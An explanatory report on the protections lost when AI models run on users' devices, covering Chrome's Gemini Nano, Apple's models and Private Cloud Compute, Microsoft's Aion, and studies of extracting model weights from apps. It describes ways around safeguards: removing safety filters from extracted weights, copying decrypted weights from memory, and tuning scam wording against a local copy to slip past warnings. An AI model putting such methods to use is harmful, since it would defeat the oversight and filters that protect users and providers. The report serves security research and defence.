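# On-Device AI Models and the Loss of Hosted-Service Protections

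## What a hosted service protects, and which models now run on devices

An on-device AI model runs on the user's own phone or computer, from a copy stored on the device. Most people first encountered AI through a hosted service such as ChatGPT, where the model runs on the provider's servers and users send it requests over the internet. In recent years, browsers, operating systems and apps have also begun to include language models that summarise pages, take dictation and warn about scams without contacting a server.

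A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep the model's inner workings secret, control the safety filters around it, limit how often people query it, detect and block abusers, correct faults for everyone at once, and withdraw the model. All six protections are harder to maintain on a device the company does not control, but they rest on different mechanisms, so losing one does not necessarily mean losing the others. Encryption or special hardware might restore some of them, and some may matter little when the model on the device is weak.

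### Weights and inference

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a much shorter description of how to combine them, called the architecture. A training program sets the weights by repeatedly feeding the model text, measuring how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. The architecture specifies how many layers of weights there are and the order in which the computer applies them. Anyone who has both the weights and the architecture can run the model without the training data, the training computers or the provider's cooperation.

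Running a model is called inference. The software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The processor combines the tokens with the weights, layer by layer, to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each new token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, so a model with 3 billion weights needs about 6 billion operations per token, which a modern phone chip can manage. Memory is the tighter limit, because the processor has to read the weights again for every token. At 16 bits each, 3 billion weights take up 6 GB. Developers therefore round the weights to fewer bits, a technique called quantization. At 4 bits each, the same model takes up 1.5 GB but loses some accuracy.

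None of this requires a network. Hosted and on-device models do the same kind of arithmetic but differ in who controls the machine.

### One request through a hosted service

When someone pastes a rental contract into a chatbot and asks about the deposit, the request reaches the provider's server with a credential that identifies the account. The server checks that the account is in good standing and within its quota, which might limit requests per hour or the amount of text sent. A safety filter, either a list of rules or a small separate model, then checks the input for things like requests for help with weapons. The main model runs only after the rental contract passes this filter, and an output filter screens the answer. The server then logs the account, the time and often the text, and the answer appears on the user's screen. Providers arrange these steps differently, and some skip or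 merge a few, but the user controls none of them.

The six protections all come out of that path:

1. Secrecy of weights: the user receives answers and never the file that produces them. A competitor cannot copy the model, and an outsider cannot retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests unless the provider offers retraining as a service.
2. Control of safety filters: the filters run on the provider's machines, where the user can neither switch them off nor study them for gaps. Someone who asks for a weapon recipe has to get past the filter as it stands.
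3. Query limits: the quota caps how fast anyone can experiment. An attacker who wants to try a hundred thousand wordings of a forbidden request has to wait, pay, or open a great many accounts.
4. Monitoring and exclusion: the log lets the provider notice patterns that no single request would give away, such as an account that assembles a piece of malware function by function. The provider can then close the account.
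5. Central correction: when somebody publishes a trick that gets past the model's refusals, the provider changes the model or the filter once, and the next request from every user meets the corrected version.
6. Withdrawal: if no correction works, the provider can switch the model off, and from that moment nobody can use it.

No hosted service has perfect protections. People talk models out of their refusals, and banned users come back under new names. A fair comparison with on-device models accounts for these failures. The protections also depend on each other. Quotas slow down the search for gaps in the filters, and a service needs user accounts to ban anyone. Keeping the weights secret matters most, because anyone with a working copy can run the model with no filter, quota or log.

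### What ships today

Google has shipped Gemini Nano, its small language model, with Chrome since 2024, according to a company statement in 9to5Google (2026). In *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM*, Google engineers Chen and Iyengar (2025) call the browser Nano's widest deployment and say the software that runs the model reaches hundreds of millions of devices across Chrome, Chromebooks and Pixel watches. The model arrives as a file named weights.bin. Android Authority reported in August 2026 that Google had confirmed the file takes up about 4 GB. Chrome needs about 20 GB of free disk space before it will download the model. According to Google's *Model management in Chrome*, the browser then downloads a complete new copy at every update and deletes the model if the disk fills up.

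Chrome uses Gemini Nano for its own features, which Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage* lists as page summaries, help with writing, tab organising and scam warnings. Since version 148, web pages can also use the model through the Prompt API, which lets a page's code send it a request in plain language and read the reply. According to Google's *The Prompt API* (2025), the computer needs either a graphics processor with more than 4 GB of memory, or 16 GB of ordinary memory and a processor with four cores. The model accepts text, images and sound but returns only text. Phones are excluded for now.

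This arrangement adds a party that a hosted service does not have, the website that calls the model, which is neither the model's provider nor the computer's owner. TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* warns that any site with an encrypted connection, which today means nearly any site, can run the model without asking the visitor, showing that the model is in use, or facing a cap on requests. TrendAI sells security software and so has reasons to sound alarmed, but Google's documentation is consistent with the warning about request caps. The only quota error the documentation describes concerns the length of a single conversation.

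In June 2026, Apple announced the third generation of its Apple Foundation Models (AFM), built with Google. Two of the five models run on devices. Apple describes AFM 3 Core as a dense model with 3 billion parameters, meaning that every weight helps produce every token. AFM 3 Core Advanced is sparse, using between 1 and 4 billion of its 20 billion parameters at any one time. It provides Siri's new voices and more accurate dictation. Only Apple's more capable hardware can run it; MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* mentions phones with 12 GB of memory. Apps reach the model through the operating system, and Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, points out that any script on a Mac can also reach it with a one-line command.

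As of December 2026, Microsoft is replacing Phi Silica, the local language model in Windows, with Aion Instruct. Microsoft's *Get started with Phi Silica* describes the older model as one that developers can build into their own apps. Microsoft tuned it for the neural processing unit, a chip for AI arithmetic, in the computers it brands Copilot+ PCs. *Microsoft Aion Instruct* (Al-Joundi, 2026) set out the replacement plan on November 13, 2026. Aion Instruct is smaller than Phi Silica, with 2.3 billion parameters against 3.8 billion, but accepts 32,000 tokens of input against 3,500. Microsoft scheduled its release to volunteer testers for late November and to everyone else for late January 2027, so most owners of these computers probably still have Phi Silica.

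The company's browser, Edge, has moved faster. For a year its built-in model was Phi-4-mini, with 4 billion parameters, and Microsoft (2026) conceded in June that the model's hardware requirements had kept it off many computers. Aion Instruct can run on machines without a graphics processor. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model*, reports that it became Edge's built-in model on November 19 and that websites can call it in a public trial of Edge's own Prompt API. Microsoft also published the weights under a licence that allows nearly any use, which makes Aion Instruct an open-weight model, one that anybody can download from the developer. In doing so, Microsoft deliberately gave up the first of the six protections for Edge's built-in model. Microsoft also intends to include in Windows a much larger model, Aion 1.0 Plan, which has 14 billion parameters and is designed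 to carry out tasks in several steps, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Microsoft Announces Aion 1.0, The On-Device SLM Family Built Into Windows*.

Some local models are built for specific tasks. Edge also carries small models that translate between more than 145 languages, and a test version recognises speech. Individual apps include their own models. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on mobile AI and defences against them, gives the example of image inpainting, in which an app fills in a missing or unwanted part of a photo on the phone itself. Microsoft's list of local AI features for Windows developers includes a similar tool, Object Erase.

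Models that create whole pictures can also run locally. The best known is Stable Diffusion, which has about a billion parameters and runs on a home computer with a decent graphics card. Its developers published its weights in August 2022. Apple's current image generator, ADM 3 Cloud, instead runs on servers, where it creates the pictures for the Image Playground app.

| Model | Where it runs | Size | Source for the size |
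|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano | Chrome on desktop computers | file of about 4 GB | Android Authority |
| AFM 3 Core | Apple devices | 3 billion parameters | Apple |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Apple's more capable devices | 20 billion parameters, 1 to 4 billion active | Apple |
| Phi Silica | Windows, until Aion Instruct replaces it | 3.8 billion parameters | Al-Joundi |
| Aion Instruct | Edge; Windows from early 2027 | 2.3 billion parameters | Al-Joundi |
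| Aion 1.0 Plan | Windows (planned) | 14 billion parameters | Tech Jacks Solutions |

### How a 20-billion-parameter model fits on a phone

Apple's larger model in that table looks too big for a phone, because its 20 billion weights would take up 40 GB at 16 bits each, more than three times the working memory of a 12 GB phone.

Compression closes much of the gap. Without opening any files, Simon traced which ones a MacBook read while the model answered, and found that the main model file is 4.95 GB, or about two bits per weight. The file would fit into 12 GB of memory, but it would take up two-fifths of the space, leaving less for whatever else the owner has open. So Apple keeps it in flash storage, which is slower but larger and also holds photos and apps, and loads only the part needed for each request.

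This works because the model is sparse. In nearly all current language models, most of the weights are in feed-forward blocks, which a designer can divide into many interchangeable parts called experts. A small routing component selects a few experts, and the rest stay idle. The usual version of this design, mixture of experts, repeats the selection for every token. That works when all the experts are in fast memory, but flash is too slow for it. Suppose flash delivers 3 GB a second and a new set of experts takes up half a gigabyte, so loading the set takes a sixth of a second. A user would hardly notice that delay once, at the start of an answer. If it came at every token, the model could produce at most six tokens a second, however fast the processor.

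Apple's design therefore selects experts for each prompt. As Apple describes it, a small dense block makes the selection based on the request, and the device copies the chosen experts from flash into working memory. Together with a large group of shared experts used for every request, they form a dense model of ordinary size, and this smaller model generates the answer. The block periodically updates its selection as the answer grows, about every 32 tokens in Simon's measurements. The number of active weights depends on the feature. Apple tested the new Siri voices and dictation with 1 billion active weights.

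Simon found that two seconds after a long request, Apple's model and its separate safety models held 2.0 GiB of memory, while an open model of the same class held about 15 GiB. Flash storage explains only part of that difference, because the whole Apple file is smaller than 5 GB and would take up far less memory than the open model even if fully loaded. The test machine was a laptop with 48 GB of memory, and a phone may behave differently. The memory savings also come with lower ability, as Apple's model came last of the four Simon compared on a set of maths problems.

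The design keeps only some of the model's weights in working memory at any moment, but all 20 billion are in a file on the device, so anyone who wants to copy the model would look there rather than in memory.

### Why companies run models locally

Companies give privacy as their first reason for running models on devices. A prompt that never leaves the laptop cannot leak from a server, and no company can train on it. Microsoft makes this point to web developers in its guide to Edge's Prompt API. Google makes it about scam detection, which would otherwise require sending the pages a person visits to a server.

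Because an on-device model doesn't need a network connection, it works offline, such as on a plane, and avoids network delays. This speed matters most in features like dictation, where users notice a lag of a fraction of a second.

On a hosted service, every request uses the provider's servers and electricity, whereas the owner of a device supplies both the hardware and the power. Chen and Iyengar note that the absence of a charge per call makes it practical to run a model for small, frequent jobs such as proofreading. The cost has mostly shifted to device owners, who do not always like it. Android Authority found Chrome users annoyed this spring to discover a multi-gigabyte file they had not asked for.

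File size also helps explain why browsers and operating systems, more than individual apps, now distribute these models. Chen and Iyengar point out that conventional machine-learning models take up megabytes while language models take up gigabytes, so a device has no room for a separate one per feature. Their solution is a single base model that all features share, with a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each task. Edge also downloads its model once for all websites. A fault in the shared model can therefore affect every feature built on it, and anyone who extracts its file gets the core of all those features.

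Some of these benefits are hard to get without losing a protection. If prompts stay on the laptop, the provider has no log to search for abuse. No server can count requests as they happen or refuse one while the model is running offline. The device could report to the provider later, but each report would reduce the privacy that justified running the model locally.

A company can protect users' privacy without running its model on their devices, though. Apple runs its three larger models on a server system, Private Cloud Compute, which Apple says never stores users' data or shares it with anyone, including Apple. Such a service gives up the log of what people ask, but the weights stay off users' devices, and Apple can still correct the model or switch it off. When a company ships the weights to users instead, speed, offline use and server costs probably matter as much as privacy.

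## What it means to possess a model

Possessing a model means having the practical ability to read, copy, alter and run it without the provider's consent. This ability matters more to which protections the provider has lost than whether the model is stored on someone's device. A Chrome user, for example, may have Gemini Nano on disk without ever having looked for the file.

### Four powers

Someone who possesses a model can see its weights and the values it computes while producing an answer, which security researchers call white-box access. Customers of a hosted service have black-box access, meaning they see only the answers. The person who possesses the model can also copy the file and change the weights or the software around them, including the safety filter. They can run the model as much as their hardware allows, and nobody else can count or refuse their requests.

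A person can have one of these powers without the others. Anyone can copy an encrypted file, but the copy is useless without the key. Someone with the weights of a very large model could read every number and still lack the hardware to run it.

Each power also threatens different protections. Reading the weights ends their secrecy and lets people search the filters for gaps. Altering the model lets people remove the filters and undo corrections. Running it without limit defeats quotas and leaves the provider with nothing to monitor. Copying it defeats withdrawal, because a provider can delete the model from every device it can reach and still miss a copy on a memory stick.

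### Release, theft and imitation

An open-weight release deliberately gives everyone all four powers. Microsoft offers the Aion Instruct weights for download, for example, so nobody needs to extract them from Edge. The licence for an open-weight model may set conditions, but the developer has no technical means of enforcing them.

Open-weight models usually come in a form that suits further training. Models inside phone apps are harder to train because, as Huang and colleagues note, mobile AI software supports only inference and disables backpropagation, the calculation used to work out how to change each weight during training. They also describe tools that convert app models back into trainable ones, so the missing calculation mostly just slows people down.

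Someone who steals a model from a server also possesses it, but only the thief gains possession. The stolen model may be far larger than any phone could run, in which case the thief needs expensive hardware to use it. A provider can try to prevent such theft by guarding its own machines, but this doesn't work for an on-device model because the provider itself sends the file to every customer.

To imitate a model, someone sends it many requests, records the answers and trains a new model to give similar ones. The new model has different weights and may behave quite differently on questions that nobody asked during the copying, but it is good enough for some purposes. In one study that Huang and colleagues describe, researchers collected requests and answers from Android apps and trained substitute models on them. They then used the substitutes to construct adversarial examples, which are inputs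 altered to make a model err. These inputs also fooled the original models, which the researchers had never opened. Keeping weights secret therefore gives incomplete protection even on a server, where query limits do much to slow imitation.

### The argument that local deployment gives up everything

The case that no protection survives on a user's device has five steps:

1. A device can run a model only if usable weights are present on it.
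2. The device holder controls the device.
3. Whoever controls the device can read and alter what is on it.
4. One successful extraction can be copied to everyone.
5. So local deployment gives up all six protections.

A device seems to need usable weights to run a model, since a processor cannot multiply by numbers it does not have. This applies to Apple's sparse model too, because Apple stores all of it on the device. The best objection is that a device can use weights that its owner cannot. A developer could put a small part of the model in a secure enclave, a part of the processor that the main operating system cannot read, and give the ordinary chip only masked weights, which are disguised by a secret transformation. The phone would then produce answers without ever holding a complete, readable copy of the model in its ordinary memory. This report later covers research on whether such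 enclave and masking schemes withstand attack.

Owners have more control over some devices than others. Apple writes in *Private Cloud Compute*, a 2024 description of its private AI servers, that "users control their own devices". But the owner of an iPhone cannot install a different operating system or inspect the memory of Apple's software. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) could switch off the built-in protections on a Mac mini and watch Apple's AI software at work. To confirm their results on an iPhone, they used a Security Research Device, a special phone that Apple provides to researchers.

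This objection applies to fewer models than one might expect. A locked phone can keep a model secret only if the model doesn't also ship on a device whose holder has full control, and the same model often ships on several kinds of device. For example, Simon found the file of Apple's largest on-device model on a MacBook. Measured extraction rates from apps, browsers and operating systems show how much difference the locks make in practice.

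Enclaves are also the main challenge to the claim that whoever controls a device can read everything on it. A more ordinary objection is that reaching a model is different from recovering it, a distinction Huang and colleagues make. A device's owner may find a file within minutes and then discover that the developer encrypted it with a home-made method, or wrote it in a format that no public software can open. But an app without an enclave has to decrypt the weights in ordinary memory before it can use them, so the owner can recover them with enough effort. The effort required can still deter people when the model is of little value to them, such as one that recognises plant leaves. The extraction rates show how often the effort has been enough.

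An operating system can check a model file's digital signature and refuse to load the file if it has been altered. But a person who has already recovered the weights can run an altered copy in other software that doesn't check the signature.

The claim about copying is the hardest to dispute, because a file of a few gigabytes takes minutes to share and only one skilled person needs to extract it. The strongest objection is that a copy goes out of date when the provider replaces the model. Somebody then has to extract the new one, although the old method will often work again. How quickly old copies lose their value depends on how often providers update and whether a free open-weight model is already as good. Developers can also hide a watermark in the weights, a pattern that lets them prove ownership of a leaked copy. This might deter a company planning to sell a rival app, but it does little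 to stop anonymous sharing.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is too strong. A person who extracts a model escapes the provider's control over that copy, but millions of others never touch the file. They keep the filter that came with the model and receive the corrected version at the next update. The premises show only that the provider can no longer impose any of the six protections on a determined device holder, or on anyone who gets a copy from that person. How bad this is depends on whom each protection was meant to restrain. A scam warning, for instance, is meant to help the device's owner, who has little reason to remove it.

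### Using a model without possessing it

The party that possesses a model on a laptop can be different from the party that uses it most. A website that calls Gemini Nano through Chrome's Prompt API can run the model only while the visitor is on the site, though with no documented cap on requests. It cannot open, copy or change the weights file. The visitor owns the computer and so has a much better claim to possess the model, but may never use it.

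Company phones also split control, in this case between employee and employer. The employee carries the phone, but the employer's management software can typically block apps, require updates and erase the device. Apple wrote its January 2026 platform security guide partly for organisations that combine its protections with their own policies. The employer can therefore restore something like central correction and withdrawal on its own phones without the model provider's help. This does not necessarily let the employer read the weights, because Apple still decides what software can see. Neither the employee nor the employer fully controls such a phone, so there may be no one who fits the description "the device holder" in the argument's second step.

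A model can run locally but still need permission from a server each time. The server sends an access token, a short digital pass unrelated to the tokens of text that a model reads. Huang and colleagues list this general approach, model authorisation, among the defences for mobile AI. Its strength depends on what the pass does. If the app only checks for a valid pass before starting the model, a person who can alter the app can delete the check. If the pass carries a key that decrypts the weights, deleting the check leaves them encrypted. But unless an enclave holds the weights, they become readable in memory after the first legitimate use, and the device's owner can then keep a copy that needs no pass.

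For everyone who does not go to this trouble, the scheme again lets the provider limit queries, refuse banned accounts and withdraw the model by no longer issuing passes. The provider learns how often these users run the model but nothing about what they ask. However, they can no longer use the model offline.

### Private Cloud Compute

Unlike people who run a model on their own device, users of Apple's Private Cloud Compute do not possess the model, but the system is designed so that Apple cannot see what they ask.

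The difficulty is that a server has to decrypt a request before a model can answer it. Apple's solution is to separate the part of the system that knows who is asking from the part that sees the question, and then to restrict what the software on the answering server can do. Combining the accounts of Apple and Dittmar and colleagues, a request goes through four stages:

1. The device proves to an identity service that it is eligible, and receives a long-lived pass specific to that user and device.
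2. It presents this pass to a second service, which returns a batch of single-use passes. The exchange goes through a relay run by another company, so Apple does not see the device's internet address.
3. The device encrypts the request so that only a small group of verified servers can open it, attaches a single-use pass, and sends both through the relay. The relay can see the address but not the question.
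4. A gateway checks the single-use pass without being able to read the request. One of the chosen servers then decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

This would achieve little if Apple could recognise the passes it had issued. To prevent that, it uses blind signatures, which allow a number to be signed without being revealed to the signer. A simplified version works with remainders after division by 33. The device picks a secret serial number, 5, and a disguise, 2. It multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and sends the 7. The service signs by raising 7 to a secret power, here also 7, and sends back the remainder, 28. The device divides 28 by its disguise to get 14. Anyone can now confirm that 14 is a valid signature for 5, because 14³ leaves a remainder of 5. But the service handled only 7 and 28, and almost any other serial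 number could have produced the same 7 with a different disguise. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and scramble the serial number first.

The answering server is the remaining weak point because it does see the question. Apple left out the usual tools for remote administrator login, and the server has no general-purpose logging. Only specific, audited records and performance figures can leave it. Apple also publishes the server software and records a fingerprint of each version in a public log that it cannot quietly edit. A user's device will encrypt a request only for servers that prove they are running a listed version. Outsiders can test that software on a Mac. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers them demonstration models for this and does not mention releasing the production weights. Apple can therefore let outsiders inspect its code while keeping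 its models secret.

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where its most capable model runs on NVIDIA's graphics processors. NVIDIA says these are Blackwell chips with Confidential Computing, its hardware protection for data while it is being processed. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists further protections from Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip, and says that user devices will still trust only software that Apple has approved. Apple can therefore still correct or withdraw the model centrally, even on another company's machines. Not all the protections were in place at the announcement, and Apple planned to phase them in over the summer.

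Apple regards the loss of monitoring as an achievement. Its security chief, Ivan Krstić, ranked cloud AI systems from level 0 to level 3 at a conference, according to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026). Conventional services, which rely largely on company policy to protect data, are at level 0. Level 2 introduces anonymous authentication, so an abuse team's ability to trace a dangerous request to an account counts as a weakness on this scale.

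Some abuse controls remain. Apple can refuse passes to ineligible devices, block a long-lived pass, and limit how many single-use passes each user gets. Dittmar and colleagues found that one long-lived pass allowed about 1,000 requests a day. They also found that as few as 400 consecutive requests in a day could trigger a second limit, which disabled the pass for one to two months. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Too Private to Tell*, measured the allowance at several million tokens per user per day. Both teams found flaws in how the system handled passes, and Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes another flaw in Private Cloud Compute that earned its finder $150,000.

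The limits held up well against people who controlled their own computers. Dittmar's team built a chat program that could send anything to Apple's server model, which Apple does not normally allow. But no change to the Mac could raise the daily limit, because Apple's servers enforced it. To run tests with thousands of questions, the researchers had to pool passes from several devices in their lab. An owner with the same control over a local model would have faced no limit. WWDC Notes' *Build with the new Apple Foundation Model on Private Cloud Compute*, a summary of an Apple developer session, reports that the server model has a quota for each user, while the on-device model has no daily cap. Quotas also serve commercial purposes. Apple gives subscribers to its paid iCloud+ service a higher limit, and MacRumors' *Apple's Fine Print* (2026) reports that Apple plans to sell expanded access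 to Siri's new AI features.

These controls cannot respond to the content of a request. Apple might notice somebody who sends thousands of requests, but not somebody who asks for one piece of malware each evening. A safety filter running beside the model on the sealed server could refuse a request, but Apple would not learn who sent it. The encrypted request also contains the long-lived pass, which Apple reserves in its documentation for future measures against abuse but was not using for that purpose as of early 2026.

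Better cryptography might restore some of the missing protections. Cloudflare, which operates one of Apple's relays, described in October 2025 how anonymous credentials could let a website block a specific malicious user without identifying that person or linking their visits. The standard was still at an early stage. Even with such credentials, a service would have to detect abuse before it could block the user, and in Apple's system that detection would have to happen inside the server that sees the request.

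Google also has a private cloud service, Private AI Compute. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company intends to store a memory on its servers so that an assistant can pick up on one device where it left off on another. Apple's original design deletes everything after each answer, but a lasting memory has to be kept, so it needs additional safeguards to stay private from the provider.

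### Three kinds of attacker

The five-step argument concerns only the device holder. Other people may also want to misuse a local model, but most of them cannot do what the device holder can. Huang and colleagues classify attackers by what they can access.

An input-level adversary controls only what goes into the model, such as a web page it is asked to summarise. A model-level adversary can access the stored file and copy it or change its weights. An execution-level adversary observes or interferes with the model while it runs, for example by copying the weights from memory once an app has decrypted them.

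Huang and colleagues consider model-level attacks the more practical, because an attacker can install the app on their own phone and take as long as they like. Execution-level attacks are also practical on the attacker's own phone, but they become much harder when the attacker must first break into a running system on someone else's phone, or when hardware isolation protects the model. The researchers consider it a strong assumption that an attacker controls the model's inputs, since a phone's owner normally decides what to photograph or type. That seems right for a camera app but less so for a browser, where strangers write nearly every page the model processes.

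One person can be different kinds of attacker at different times. A fraudster who wants to get past a browser's scam warnings can extract the model from their own laptop, test messages against it until they find wording it misses, and put that wording on a website. Against their victims, the fraudster is only an input-level adversary, with no access to the victims' devices or copies of the model. Having one copy makes it easier to attack the others, but the fraudster still has to get people to visit the page. Huang and colleagues make the general point that access to a local model does not by itself give an attacker control over what other people's models receive.

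Research on defences has concentrated on protecting models from device owners, and developers have far fewer proposals to draw on for protecting owners from other people. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works published between 2019 and 2025. About a quarter of the attack papers dealt with theft of the model or other intellectual property, compared with half of the defence papers. Roughly a third of the attack papers covered adversarial attacks, which use deceptive inputs like the fraudster's, but the reviewers found no defence paper that addressed them.

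## How models are extracted from apps, browsers and operating systems

The two main ways to extract a model from a device are reading its file from storage and copying its weights from memory while the app runs. The first works if the developer left the file unencrypted, and the second often works even if the developer encrypted it.

### Reading the file from storage

An Android app is a compressed archive that anyone can unpack on an ordinary computer. It contains the app's code, images and usually the model, if the app has one. Most developers run their models with one of a few frameworks, ready-made programs for loading weights and doing the arithmetic, and each framework has its own file formats. A file ending in .tflite, for example, is almost certainly a model for Google's TensorFlow Lite. Model files normally describe the architecture as well as the weights, so anyone who copies one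 can run it in the same framework, which is typically free to download.

Security researchers call this static analysis because it doesn't require running the app. It also works on iPhone apps. In their survey, Huang and colleagues describe a study that identified models in iOS apps by their file extensions. Some developers compile the model into the app's code so that there is no separate model file, but the survey also covers REDLC, a tool that reconstructs a trainable model from such code.

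### Copying the weights from memory

An encrypted model file looks like random bytes to anyone without the key. But the app itself has to get past the encryption every time its owner uses the model:

1. The app reads the encrypted file from storage.
2. It obtains the key, which the developer has hidden in the app's code or sends from a server.
3. It decrypts the file into a block of working memory.
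4. The framework reads the weights from that block and runs the model.
5. The app releases the block so that other software can use the memory.

The app obtains the key and decrypts the model on a machine the attacker owns, so the attacker can take the key when the app obtains it, or the weights at any time between decryption and when the app releases them from memory. A stronger cipher would not help, because the attacker doesn't need to break it. Encryption suits private messages because the sender trusts the recipient and wants to keep out everyone in between, whereas the developer of an on-device model wants to keep the weights from the recipient.

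Sun, Sun and colleagues (*Mind Your Weight(s)*, 2020) tested how hard it is to extract models from memory. They installed apps on their own phones and inserted monitoring code into each running app with a free, widely available tool. By default they copied the model just before the app released the memory, when the weights were sure to be complete and decrypted. If that failed, they copied the app's whole working memory or watched the functions that load and decrypt models. They recognised a model among the captured data by the names of its layers or by its size, since a decrypted model usually occupies a block as large as the encrypted file.

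The default method recovered 12 of the 15 extracted models the researchers list. Apps could wipe the decrypted weights sooner, which would give an attacker less time to copy them. However, a language model needs its weights for every token, so they must stay available while it generates text. Apple's sparse design would make copying the model from memory more laborious, because each prompt loads only some of the experts. An attacker relying on memory alone would have to send many varied prompts to collect them all.

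Some developers had added further layers of protection. One app encrypted both its model and the code that ran it, and the researchers found the model by searching a copy of the app's whole memory. A lending app had encrypted each of its models, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive, but it still had to decrypt both layers before it could check an identity card. The makers of a malware detector left the model unencrypted but encrypted its inputs, more than a thousand features of the app it was inspecting. They apparently assumed that nobody could use the model without knowing what inputs it needed. The researchers recovered the input format by watching the app decrypt it.

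Obfuscation, a newer approach, tries to make the weights misleading even in memory. For instance, an app could store one layer's weights at double their true value and halve the results in the next layer. A tool called DynaMO uses more elaborate transformations. According to Huang and colleagues, it cut the share of weights that an attacker could extract from about 99% to 53%, but used 28% more working memory. That increase would be a bigger problem for a language model that already takes up gigabytes. The survey lists a basic limit of obfuscation as an open problem. The disguised parts still have to combine into the original model whenever the app runs, and an attacker who watches this happen can learn how to undo the disguise. The main way around this is to keep the key and the decrypted weights in a secure enclave.

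### How many apps protect their models

Sun and colleagues also ran the first large survey of model protection in mobile apps. They collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, unpacked them and searched for frameworks and model files.

To detect encryption without trying to open each file, they measured its entropy, which describes how evenly the 256 possible byte values occur in it. If *p*ᵢ is the share of bytes with value *i*, then the entropy is

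H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

A file in which every byte value is equally common scores log₂ 256, or 8 bits, the maximum. Well-encrypted files score extremely close to this, while unencrypted model files contain patterns and typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. The researchers set their threshold for encryption at 7.99. Compressed files also score highly, so the researchers excluded them by file type.

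They found 1,468 apps with on-device models, 602 of which (41%) had no encryption. For those apps, stealing a model meant downloading the app and unpacking it. The rate varied greatly between stores:

| Store | Apps collected | Apps with on-device models | Share of those with encrypted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 12,711 | 178 | 26% |
| Tencent My App | 2,192 | 159 | 59% |
| 360 Mobile Assistant | 31,850 | 1,131 | 66% |

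The 41% figure therefore mostly describes one Chinese store. On Google Play, about three-quarters of the apps left their models unprotected. The difference may arise partly because many apps use models bought from specialist companies, some of which supply encryption with their software. More than 79% of apps using the framework of SenseTime, a Chinese company that sells face-recognition models, had encrypted models, compared with about 20% of apps using Google's TensorFlow. Companies that sell models have an obvious reason to protect them, which app developers may not share if they only need a feature to work.

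These counts are approximate. In a test on 219 apps known to contain models, the search missed 30, mainly because the apps used obscure frameworks. High entropy also does not always mean encryption. When the researchers looked closely at 23 Google Play apps that their software had marked as encrypted, they found that two did not encrypt their models and one had no model.

Of the 866 apps that appeared to have encrypted models, the study's researchers tried 82 and got the AI feature to run in only 29. Many of the others were banking or lending apps that required a local phone number or bank account. The researchers extracted models from 18 of the 29, or 62%, although the study's most quoted figure is 66%. The sample was small, and they gave priority to apps that looked easy and allowed about two hours for each, so the result is a poor estimate of how many protected apps a determined attacker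 could extract models from. The true number could well be higher, because the researchers deliberately kept their tool simple.

Many apps shared models, so an attacker did not need to break into each app separately. The 18 successful extractions exposed models used in 347 apps, or two-fifths of the apps with encrypted models. One SenseTime model, which checks that the camera is pointed at a live person rather than a photograph, appeared in 81 apps. Anyone who extracted it from the least protected of those apps would also have the model used by the other 80.

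Most of the extracted models processed images to track faces, recognise people or read identity cards. All were tiny by current standards. The largest, used by the malware detector, was 20 MB, while Chrome's current copy of Gemini Nano is about 200 times that size.

When the researchers contacted 12 large companies whose models they had extracted, five replied. One had not known that its unencrypted models could leak, and another had not considered what a leak might lead to. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of those companies was waiting for hardware that could. The fifth, which encrypted its models, began discussing stronger protection. At least some of these companies had therefore left their models exposed without weighing the risk.

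### Later measurements

Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), one of whom also worked on the 2020 study, reviewed the field in *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*. They argued that earlier researchers had not understood the security of on-device models deeply enough, which left a gap between research and practice.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, give an example of that gap. They tried the 2020 memory method on several real apps, and it failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. Some of the captured models lacked the descriptions of inputs and outputs that people need to use them. Other apps used decryption functions that the tool did not recognise, so it copied blocks of memory before any weights were in them. Home-made encryption can evidently defeat a standard tool, at least until somebody studies the particular app.

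The same researchers also provide a newer, indirect measure of the extraction rate through THEMIS, a tool that adds ownership marks to models in finished apps. To add a mark, THEMIS has to extract the model, change some weights and rebuild the app. It succeeded on 327 of 403 Google Play apps, or 81%, so it must have recovered usable models from at least that many. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to unknown decryption functions and to protections against rebuilding apps. Protections against rebuilding do not prevent copying, so an attacker could probably have stolen models from more than 81% of the apps. The figure covers both encrypted and unencrypted models in Google's format, so it is not comparable with the 62% for encrypted models alone.

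Together, these studies suggest that anyone with moderate technical skill can extract most on-device models from Android apps, and that encryption stops some people who would otherwise copy them. They provide little evidence about language models, which few apps contained when the researchers collected their samples. The best-documented extraction of a language model is from a browser.

### Gemini Nano

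In June 2024 Google was testing Gemini Nano in Chrome Canary, the experimental version of its browser. Chrome downloaded the model as an ordinary file. Willison (2024), in *Chrome Prompt Playground*, described finding the file, about 1.7 GB, in the browser's folder on a Mac.

An unofficial copy of Gemini Nano's weights was already circulating by June 25, when Browsertech Digest's *Trying out Chrome's Gemini API* (2024) mentioned it. A user called wave-on-discord had posted one, *gemini-nano*, to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The main file was 1.78 GB, and obtaining it did not require breaking any encryption.

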